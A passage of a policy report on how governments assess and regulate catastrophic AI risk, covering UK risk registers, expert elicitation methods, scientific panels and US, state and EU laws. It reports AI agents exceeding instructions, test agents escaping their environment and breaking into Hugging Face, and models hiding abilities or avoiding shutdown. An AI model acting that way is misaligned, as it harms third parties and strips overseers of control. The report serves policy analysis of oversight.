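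In its December 2021 report *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a House of Lords committee criticised this approach for its short time horizon and for ranking risks by likelihood, which tended to neglect improbable disasters. It wanted the government to prepare for a wider range of shocks. Citing the committee, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) write in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. The government's stated horizon is now two to five years, which partly addresses the criticism. The likelihood floor shouldn't exclude extinction from AI, because even the superforecasters' estimate works out at about 1 in 20,000 a year.

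Covid-19 exposed another weakness. Pandemic influenza topped the register from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that the preparations didn't anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread. The UK government has since widened its pandemic scenario to cover all five routes of transmission. In a June 2025 update on its response to the Covid-19 inquiry, it called its reforms to the risk assessment extensive but accepted that it had to go further.

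The register lists AI mainly as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term challenge, rather than an "acute" one, meaning an event that needs an emergency response. AI also has a chapter in the UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 such risks. In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, didn't commit to that but said the science department's separate AI risk register already included them.

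The July 2026 edition added seven risks, including several cyber threats and interference in elections and other democratic processes. According to Defence Online (2026), AI is making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common. In its accompanying resilience report, the Cabinet Office listed AI under longer-term challenges, with examples such as deepfakes and attacks on supply chains.

The classification matters because acute risks get a worst-case scenario and a response plan. An AI system that escaped and began attacking hospitals would need a response within hours, so "chronic" is a poor label for that danger. The government seems to have recognised this. In October 2026, it began planning for serious incidents involving AI agents, after several had exceeded their instructions over the summer. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)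 warns that such an incident could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. The summer's incidents appear to have prompted this planning more than the register did.

### What scientific panels can and can't settle

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to a shared scientific assessment of AI risk. The first edition, published in January 2025, described AI's future as "remarkably uncertain", a phrase Rowe highlights in *AI safety report*, a trade-press summary. That edition reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others considered it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition explains in more detail what would have to go wrong, but neither edition gives its own probability of losing control of AI.

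This describes a disagreement accurately, but an official can't learn from it how many experts are in each group or what "likely" means. Readers may also remember the more concrete dangers. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* opens with deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks. The safety report's effect on policy is hard to trace because it makes no policy recommendations.

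The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has stricter rules about wording. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. The IPCC separately rates its confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. It generally gives a likelihood only when its confidence is high.

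That last rule would prevent an AI report from giving a likelihood for loss of control, because the evidence is weak and experts disagree. The wording would also be too coarse for extinction, since "exceptionally unlikely" would cover both the superforecasters' 0.38% and a risk of one in a billion. Defined terms for confidence would still help readers avoid mistaking weak evidence for a low probability. An AI panel could add the range of experts' estimates and label it as opinion.

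Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which is slow but makes it awkward for them to reject the findings later. The AI report's writers have the final say over its contents, so they can work faster and more independently, but no government has agreed to their conclusions.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The panel is mandated to produce an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary for a meeting open to all UN members. This gives it a wider audience than the AI Safety Report has, but its mandate excludes military AI, so governments will need to get advice on AI in weapons or nuclear command elsewhere.

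### Advice from government testing bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute has a much shorter route to ministers because it is a research organisation inside the science department. On 29 November 2026, its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. They believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham read two passages from the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and the committee member who had asked about AI published the exchange (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

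The *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) also warned of weaknesses in current safety techniques. A passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) says there is "no reliable evidence" that these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

The quoted passages give no probability, and "could" might mean anything from 1% to 60%. Burnham nevertheless called for an international agreement that humans must stay in control of AI. He announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and four principles for a global agreement, covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. The institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, according to *We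 need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

The letter probably wasn't the only cause of all this. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of Britain's agenda for its G20 presidency, and had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date. He told the committee that his intervention came from those conversations as well as from the institute. The letter may only have given official backing to a decision he was already close to making.

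The institute's measurements may be more useful to officials than its general warnings. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. That is roughly a fivefold increase each year, and the newest models were well above the trend. The institute or an outside team can repeat such a test, and officials can set a date to review policy if the trend continues.

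Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make companies let it test unreleased models and relies on their goodwill. That could make it reluctant to publish findings that embarrass them, although Cavanaugh and Camilleri also credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee adds in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The MPs also found that Britain has not defined what harms or risks are acceptable, and they think the government, answerable to Parliament, should do so. Without that definition, the institute can report how capable a model is but not whether it is safe enough.

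The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Department of Commerce. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it. It also tests companies' models under voluntary agreements. In September 2025, it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. The evaluation is relevant to safety, but also to national competition, which the administration cares about more.

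### What intelligence agencies tell legislators

American intelligence agencies send Congress an unclassified Annual Threat Assessment. Klippenstein (2026), in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, quotes three passages on AI from the 2026 edition. In them, the agencies call it essential that "humans maintain control of the machines", recommend careful engineering to reduce the risks of AI autonomy before wide deployment, and expect AI to have a significant impact on national security. None of the three passages gives a probability or mentions extinction.

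Klippenstein also lists the AI dangers identified in a Department of Homeland Security assessment from autumn 2024: disinformation, cybercrime, radicalisation, the spread of knowledge about chemical and biological weapons, and attacks on AI systems themselves. Klippenstein concludes that AI magnifies existing threats and that the agencies' silence on extinction is a reason to doubt the more dramatic warnings.

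The unclassified assessment's omission of extinction risk is weak evidence of what intelligence agencies think about it. The agencies know most about what foreign governments and terrorists intend to do, and an AI system that escaped from an American company wouldn't fit easily into that work. They may also hold classified assessments. But Klippenstein's account suggests that a member of Congress who relied on the unclassified assessment would learn that control of AI matters without learning that some researchers think losing control could kill everyone.

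In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress required the executive branch to make a broader assessment of the threats that might end civilisation over the next 30 years, a far longer horizon than Britain's. RAND wrote the resulting study for the Department of Homeland Security. It described AI as "adding entropy and chaos" to problems people already face, and noted that this didn't require superintelligence.

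In Britain, the head of MI5 warned in an annual speech in October 2026 that rogue actors were interested in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cited the speech in its report the following month as part of its case for stronger safeguards. Intelligence officials' views therefore reach legislators, mainly on misuse.

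### How to collect experts' probabilities

Governments that want numerical estimates of AI risk need a better method than asking whichever experts they know. One such method is structured expert elicitation, a set procedure for collecting, questioning and combining experts' probabilities. Saeri and colleagues used one form of it, the Delphi method, for their 2025 estimates. Another form, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), adds a discussion between the experts.

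Suppose a government wants to know whether, by the end of 2028, an AI system will copy itself out of a developer's computers and keep running for a week without anyone stopping it. Under the IDEA protocol, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The organisers define the event precisely enough that everyone will later agree on whether it happened, and recruit experts with different backgrounds.
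2. Each expert studies the evidence and privately gives a lowest plausible probability, a highest one and a best guess, with reasons.
3. A facilitator shows the group all the answers without names. The experts discuss why they differ, and the facilitator corrects misunderstandings but doesn't push for agreement.
4. Each expert privately gives a second set of answers.
5. The organisers average the second answers and publish the spread and the main reasons along with the average.

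The discussion can reveal that two people who seemed to disagree were picturing different events, which is a common problem with p(doom) estimates. A confident speaker can also sway the group during the discussion, so participants give their final answers privately.

The IDEA protocol usually gives every expert the same weight. Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, developed a method that gives more weight to people who do well on a test. The organisers ask questions from the same field whose answers they know but the experts don't. For each, experts give three values: one they think the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. Then

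weight = calibration × information

An expert's calibration is high if the true answers fall inside and outside their ranges about as often as they should, and their information is high if the ranges are narrow. An expert whose calibration is below a chosen minimum gets no weight.

Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who are better calibrated and whose ranges are more informative. In a hypothetical example, two experts each give ranges for the answers to 20 questions. If an expert is perfectly calibrated, one true answer should fall below the expert's range, nine in its lower part, nine in its upper part and one above it. Expert A's results are 1, 8, 10 and 1. Expert B's are 5, 5, 5 and 5, which shows that B was far too sure of the answers. The calibration score is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated person would do at least this badly through bad luck, and it is 0.97 for A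 and 0.00014 for B. Even if B's ranges were twice as informative, A would get more than 99.9% of the weight. If A then gave a 2% chance that an AI system will escape by 2028 and B gave 20%, a simple average would be 11%, but Cooke's method would give about 2%.

A result like this depends on whether the test questions measure the right skill. They might do so for forecasts of an AI escape by 2028, since researchers can write questions about recent AI incidents and evaluations. They are less likely to do so for forecasts of extinction by 2100. Forecasters' accuracy in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to their estimates of existential risk, so Cooke's method might give nearly all the weight to one side of the debate because of that side's skill at something other than forecasting extinction.

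A single average can't represent two groups of experts who disagree about how AI systems will behave. If half of them put the risk at 0.1% and half at 20%, the average is about 10%, which none of them believes. A government would learn more by asking every expert for two more estimates, one assuming that people can always switch the systems off and one assuming that they can't. It could then fund research into which assumption is right.

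### Scenarios with an insurer's estimate attached

Expert elicitation also can't put a probability on a disaster nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) regard this as the main weakness of AI risk analysis. They propose that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios, that insurance underwriters independently estimate each one's likelihood and cost, and that decision-makers then combine the results. The two groups would repeat the process regularly so that each could learn from the other.

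American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In a 2024 exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, time of day, wind and amount of radioactive caesium (15,000 curies). Although no such attack had happened, insurers could use these details to work out which of their customers' buildings and workers would be in the path of the dust.

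Carpenter and colleagues use a standard insurance model, in which disasters arrive at random and each causes a loss of uncertain size. The expected loss per year is

yearly rate of each kind of disaster × its average loss, added up over all kinds

Suppose past cyberattacks of one kind have happened every ten years and cost $10 billion each, an average of $1 billion a year. The scenario team imagines an AI system disabling many banks at once. The underwriters think this would happen once in 200 years and cost $300 billion, which adds $1.5 billion to the expected annual loss. An analyst who counted only past events would miss more than half of that loss.

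They argue that the process can also reduce excessive fear, because a vague catastrophe may look much less likely once someone has to describe every step. That is plausible, but detail can also mislead, because people often find a vivid story more believable as it gets longer, even though each added detail makes it less probable. Keeping the storytellers independent of the underwriters should help, and Carpenter and colleagues' model supports doing so.

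The larger difficulty is that underwriters know how radioactive dust spreads and what buildings cost, but they don't have comparable knowledge of how an AI system might resist control. Their estimates of that would be opinions, like the survey results. An insurer can estimate the cost of a disabled bank, but extinction would leave no claims to pay. The proposal therefore suits cyberattacks and other catastrophes that people would survive.

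### Planning without a probability

Mengesha and colleagues want governments to ask what they would need to be able to do in a crisis, instead of first ranking crises by likelihood. For example, officials can ask who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers, which agency would be in charge, and who has the legal power to shut the computers down. They can discover that nobody has these responsibilities without estimating how likely the scenario is.

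The proposal covers loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each, the researchers chose scenarios that differ as much as possible, for example in whether the harm is deliberate. They then list actions a government might take, such as containing a model or coordinating with other countries. For each action in each scenario, they ask whether it would be relevant, whether the government could improvise it in time, whether there is a substitute, how much it would help, and what harm it might do to others.

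A full exercise would compare 65 capabilities with 28 scenarios, or 1,820 combinations. The pilot covered only 13 capabilities, and no more than two people rated each. All but one of the 13 would generally need advance preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of them at once, so a single gap could make the response fail. Coordination within and between governments ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities, but it was rarely decisive. Containing a model already in use mattered in fewer scenarios but changed the outcome more often.

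Mengesha and colleagues accept that these results are too limited to set a budget. Their own team produced the ratings, and most of the responses had never been tried. The choice of scenarios can also bring assumptions about probability back in unnoticed. American planners once built a list of national capabilities from 15 scenarios. Because 12 of these involved terrorism, the list was skewed towards it.

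The approach still suits the cheapest decisions. Naming a lead agency for each kind of AI crisis, for example, costs little and would be useful whichever forecast is right. Britain already tests 23 general response capabilities that each year's plans depend on, including those for emergencies it can't predict, so officials could add AI scenarios to those tests without first reclassifying AI from a "chronic" risk to an "acute" one. The approach doesn't help them decide whether to pay for an expensive precaution, because that depends on how likely the crisis is.

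### Forecasting the warning signs

Some short-run forecasts concern events that would be warning signs, such as a model that hides its abilities from testers or one that can copy itself and avoid shutdown. A government could collect probabilities for such events every few months and attach an if-then protocol to each one.

In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute reported on a test of whether warning signs could settle the argument over AI risk. The 22 participants were split between a worried group, whose median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and a sceptical group, whose median was 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Participants expected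 the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of 20.

Officials therefore shouldn't wait for a warning sign to produce agreement about extinction. They don't need that agreement to respond to a model that can avoid shutdown, because such a model could cause serious harm well short of extinction. The summer's incidents led British ministers to begin planning for rogue agents without endorsing any estimate of p(doom).

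### Who counts as an expert?

People with the most direct knowledge of advanced AI often work for the companies that build it. When MPs opened their inquiry in October 2026, they first heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then from representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally from the AI Security Institute and government officials. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes how the committee put the former employees' evidence to the companies. This is a good way to expose disagreement, but the industry had shaped the views of both groups.

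Industry also has private access. Ministers at Britain's science department meet companies far more often than they meet anyone else, and Burnham consulted the heads of AI laboratories before announcing the four principles. He told MPs that some people in the laboratories had asked for intervention. But companies can choose what to tell a prime minister, and Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its safety work.

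In Washington, the dispute has been about who pays for legislators' advisers. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was using the Horizon Institute for Public Service to fund fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that the fellows would lead Congress to focus on extinction risk rather than present harms, and to support licensing rules that might favour companies with ties to Open Philanthropy. Horizon denied that it pushed any policy or told fellows what to think.

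Two months later, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting another group of AI fellows in Congress, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The objection to private funding therefore applies to people on several sides of the debate. Private funding doesn't show that the advice was wrong or that any fellow changed a bill, but a donor who chooses which specialists to fund in Congress has some influence even without giving them instructions.

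Congress relies on such fellows partly because it has few technical staff of its own. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which used to provide them. Publicly funded advisers would reduce the dependence on donors, though many would still have worked in the industry or hope to. Structured elicitation can partly help, because organisers can publish who took part and who pays them, and report the answers of company staff, academics and forecasters separately. Officials could then see whether a high or low estimate comes from only one group.

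## What do existing laws require once a risk has been assessed?

Laws on catastrophic AI risk mostly require developers to assess the danger, publish how they manage it and report accidents. None of the laws, agreements and bills described here sets a maximum probability of disaster. Of those in force, only the European Union's AI Act lets a regulator take a model off the market because of its risk. Elsewhere, a company can release a model even if its assessment finds alarming risks, as long as it reports the assessment correctly.

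### What Congress asked for in 2022

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which led to the RAND study, requires the US government to assess the worst threats but doesn't require anyone to reduce them. It gave the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) a year to report to Congress and requires a new report every ten years. Congress wanted experts to estimate the likelihood and consequences of those threats.

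RAND published its study in October 2024, ten months after the deadline. It covers AI alongside dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids, but gives no probability of extinction from AI. It also predates the incidents of summer 2026, and the next report isn't due until the 2030s.

After the first report, the act gives FEMA 180 days to supplement the federal emergency plans with a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe. The government must then test the strategy in an exercise and send Congress recommendations. These steps could help people survive a disaster that had already begun, but they place no duty on AI developers. The act requires the same steps whether the assessed risk of extinction is high or low.

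### California dropped its limit on risk

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, did include a loose limit on risk. It would have forbidden developers to release a very large model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable critical harm. Before training a model, developers would have needed a way to shut it down completely, and they would also have needed an outside audit every year. Courts apply similar standards to "unreasonable risk" in negligence cases, so a judge or jury might eventually have decided how much risk was too much, even though the bill set no numerical threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

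SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has no such ban. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with revenue above $500 million a year that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must do four things:

1. Publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and what they do about it.
2. Publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises their assessment of its catastrophic risks.
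3. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.
4. Tell the same office about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

Most of this took effect on 1 January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

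The state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework or for misleading people about catastrophic risk. But the company writes the framework, so a company that openly tolerated a 5% chance of catastrophe and kept to its framework would seem to comply. The act would still have some value in that case, because legislators, investors and customers could see the 5% figure and object to it.

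California has since moved towards outside checks. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes two more bills that Newsom signed in 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations, by January 2028, to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 requires a register of AI auditors a year later and bars unregistered auditors from selling the audits it covers. Neither bill includes the shutdown requirement from SB 1047.

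### New York's 72-hour deadline

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely resembles SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and the same definition of catastrophic risk. Large developers must register with a new state office and publish a safety framework. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that the state's public records law doesn't apply to these reports. SB 53 exempts its incident reports too. Secrecy may make companies more candid and keep security flaws from attackers, but it prevents outside researchers from learning from the incidents.

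New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, which takes effect in 2027. All three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

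New York also dropped a limit on risk from its AI bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the text closer to California's law.

The fines are tiny compared with the harm. The Department of Transportation values a life at $14.2 million, which puts the loss from fifty deaths, the number a catastrophe has to exceed under both acts, at $710 million. The highest fine for a first violation is about a seven-hundredth of that. The risk of lawsuits and lost customers probably gives companies a stronger reason to be careful than the fines do.

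### Would the state laws have caught the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped their testing environment. By OpenAI's own account, it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

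This exposes two weaknesses in the duty to report. A company can't report an accident it hasn't noticed, however short the deadline. Both states also treat loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in that hurt nobody wouldn't count as loss of control. It might count in California under another part of the definition, for models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An official who wanted early warnings would lower these thresholds, since near misses are far more common than disasters.

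California's complaint cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. States can therefore act against a careless developer without an AI-specific law. But they usually have to wait until something has gone wrong, which would be too late if the accident caused human extinction.

### Attempts to override state laws

Federal politicians have tried repeatedly to stop states from regulating AI, so far without success:

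- **Summer 2025:** Senator Ted Cruz tried to attach a moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, as the Center for American Progress (2025) recounts.
- **November 2025:** Republicans tried to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass (Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*). A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*.
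- **December 2025:** President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A president can tell federal agencies to challenge state laws, but can't repeal those laws.
- **June 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill. WLF (2026), a pro-business legal foundation, argues that any override will need this kind of bipartisan compromise.

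The draft by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law. In exchange, states would lose the power to make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording would probably cover most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

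There is a reasonable case for one national rule, since an AI accident in California could harm people in every state, and three slightly different reporting systems add paperwork without much safety. But if Congress replaced the state laws with similar disclosure duties and barred stricter ones, the country would lose its main way to test stronger rules. For anyone worried about catastrophe, a federal law that let the government stop a dangerous model would be a much better replacement.

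### What the White House accord adds

The accord that six companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026 covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Vice President JD Vance presented it as a way to work with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

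It had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX then agreed to two deadlines, which a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes:

- By **31 December 2026**, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It will also announce a process for introducing controls that "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".
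- By **31 January 2027**, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

The accord responds to evidence, since its controls target the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face attack. But the companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are also voluntary and that the auditors have no date by which to finish. The published deadlines don't require a company to hold back a model if its auditor finds a serious danger.

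Two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups had urged the Senate to do almost the opposite, by requiring independent audits and having the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. In their letter, they argued that voluntary transparency shows outsiders only what the companies allow.

In August, the White House gave a few technology companies the outline of a separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. LaCasse reported in September that the White House had still not published the details, and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy was suing to obtain them. Without those details, outsiders can't tell what the reviewers are looking for or what result would worry the government.

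### When can Europe's AI Office intervene?

The EU's AI Act sets out the most complete process for turning a risk assessment into a decision. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold, has such risk. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

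These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The delay that the Commission proposed in November 2025 applies to the act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and does not change these dates.

The act doesn't define an acceptable level of risk. A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to show that they comply, and its safety chapter makes them set the level themselves. For each systemic risk, a developer that signs the code must:

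1. define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached;
2. explain why a model that stays within the chosen tiers is acceptably safe;
3. leave a safety margin for errors and for changes in the model;
4. go ahead with development or release only if it judges the risks acceptable.

The EU's code of practice goes further than California's SB 53 by making a developer's decision about whether to proceed depend on its risk assessment. Suppose a developer decides that, without strong safeguards, it is unacceptable for a model to be able to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. If its tests can't rule out that ability, it has to add the safeguards or stop. But each developer sets its own limit, so another could choose a more permissive one. The EU's AI Office can challenge a weak justification, though it has no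 official figure for acceptable risk to compare it with. Developers can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in July 2025, and show that they comply with the AI Act in some other way.

The act also lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the AI Office a formal warning, called a "qualified alert", if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or thinks that a model belongs in the systemic-risk group. The panel has to give the facts and its reasons, but it doesn't need to state a probability.

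After an alert, the Commission may demand information from the developer and evaluate the model. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It doesn't have to do any of this. Still, the alert gives expert concern a legal status it lacks in Britain, where the AI Security Institute's letter mattered because the prime minister chose to act on it.

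European fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $30 billion, the maximum is $900 million, which is 300 times New York's maximum for a repeated violation.

The act's main gap is that it generally excludes research and testing on models that aren't yet on the market, so it is unclear how far it would apply to an accident like the Hugging Face attack, which involved experimental models. SB 53 is stronger here because it requires developers to report on the risks of internal use. A recall also can't retrieve model weights that people have already downloaded.

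### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two companies have let outsiders work inside the company, which none of these laws requires. One of them, Anthropic, gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own staff's in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the METR employees to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

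OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026).

These assessors may learn things that no published framework would reveal, such as whether staff ignored a warning. But they have less power than the bank examiners they have been compared to. A bank must give its examiners access, and their regulator can order it to stop an unsafe practice. METR gets access only if the company agrees, and it can publish a warning but can't delay a release.

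Redactions and delays also matter more for AI than in a slower-moving industry, since a report that comes out three months late may describe a model that has already been replaced. Confidentiality is a legitimate concern, because a full account of a model's dangerous abilities could help people misuse it. A government could partly solve this by requiring the full report for itself even when the public gets a redacted one.

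### Bills that would let governments stop a model

Several proposals in Congress would give the government the power that the accord and the state laws lack. None had become law by early December, and any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Developers would have to submit advanced systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which would look for dangers including loss of control. A developer that released a system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no standard that a system must meet, but the department would use the test results to propose permanent rules to Congress.

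A second bill, from Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, seemed more likely to pass. In early September, people involved thought it was the only AI safety bill that could pass before 2027, and that the senators might introduce it within a week (Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). It would create a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps (Reuters (2026), in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*).

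The draft Senate bill would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court. Stan (2026) reports these terms in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, and adds that the draft would override state AI laws and that the senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. That disagreement matters because whoever runs the tests largely controls the evidence the government would use to block a model. The bill's scope was also uncertain, since Cruz described it as dealing with biological and nuclear threats, which might leave out loss of control.

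By 29 September, the talks had stalled. Cruz said the committee could now consider a bill only in the "lame duck" session between the November election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The senators had not published a text during the September negotiations.

Other proposals are more drastic. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, members of both parties introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down AI systems that could cause "catastrophic harm" (Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). In September, Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development more broadly. Representative Ro Khanna wanted a new federal agency, mandatory certification of new models and criminal penalties for companies.

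The emergency shutdown powers that British MPs proposed in March 2026 could contain an escaped system if officials noticed it in time and knew which computers it was using. They wouldn't help officials decide whether a company should release the system. A ban on superintelligence would apply before any emergency and wouldn't require an estimate of a particular model's risk, but legislators would need a definition of superintelligence that a court could apply before anyone had built it.

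### Which instruments limit risk, and which only reveal it?

Where the instruments below limit risk, they use words such as "unreasonable" or "acceptable" and leave a company, an official or a court to decide what the words mean. None sets a numerical limit for AI like Britain's limit of 1 in 10,000 for industrial hazards.

| Instrument | Position in early December 2026 | Who assesses, and who gets the result | What must follow | Maximum acceptable risk |
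|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | In force since 2022 | Homeland Security and FEMA, for Congress | Emergency plan, exercise and recommendations | None |
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | Developers and outside auditors, for the state | No release if the risk is unreasonable | In words: "unreasonable risk" |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Developers, for the public and the state | Disclosure, and compliance with the developer's own framework | None |
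| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Developers, for the public and the state | Registration and disclosure | None |
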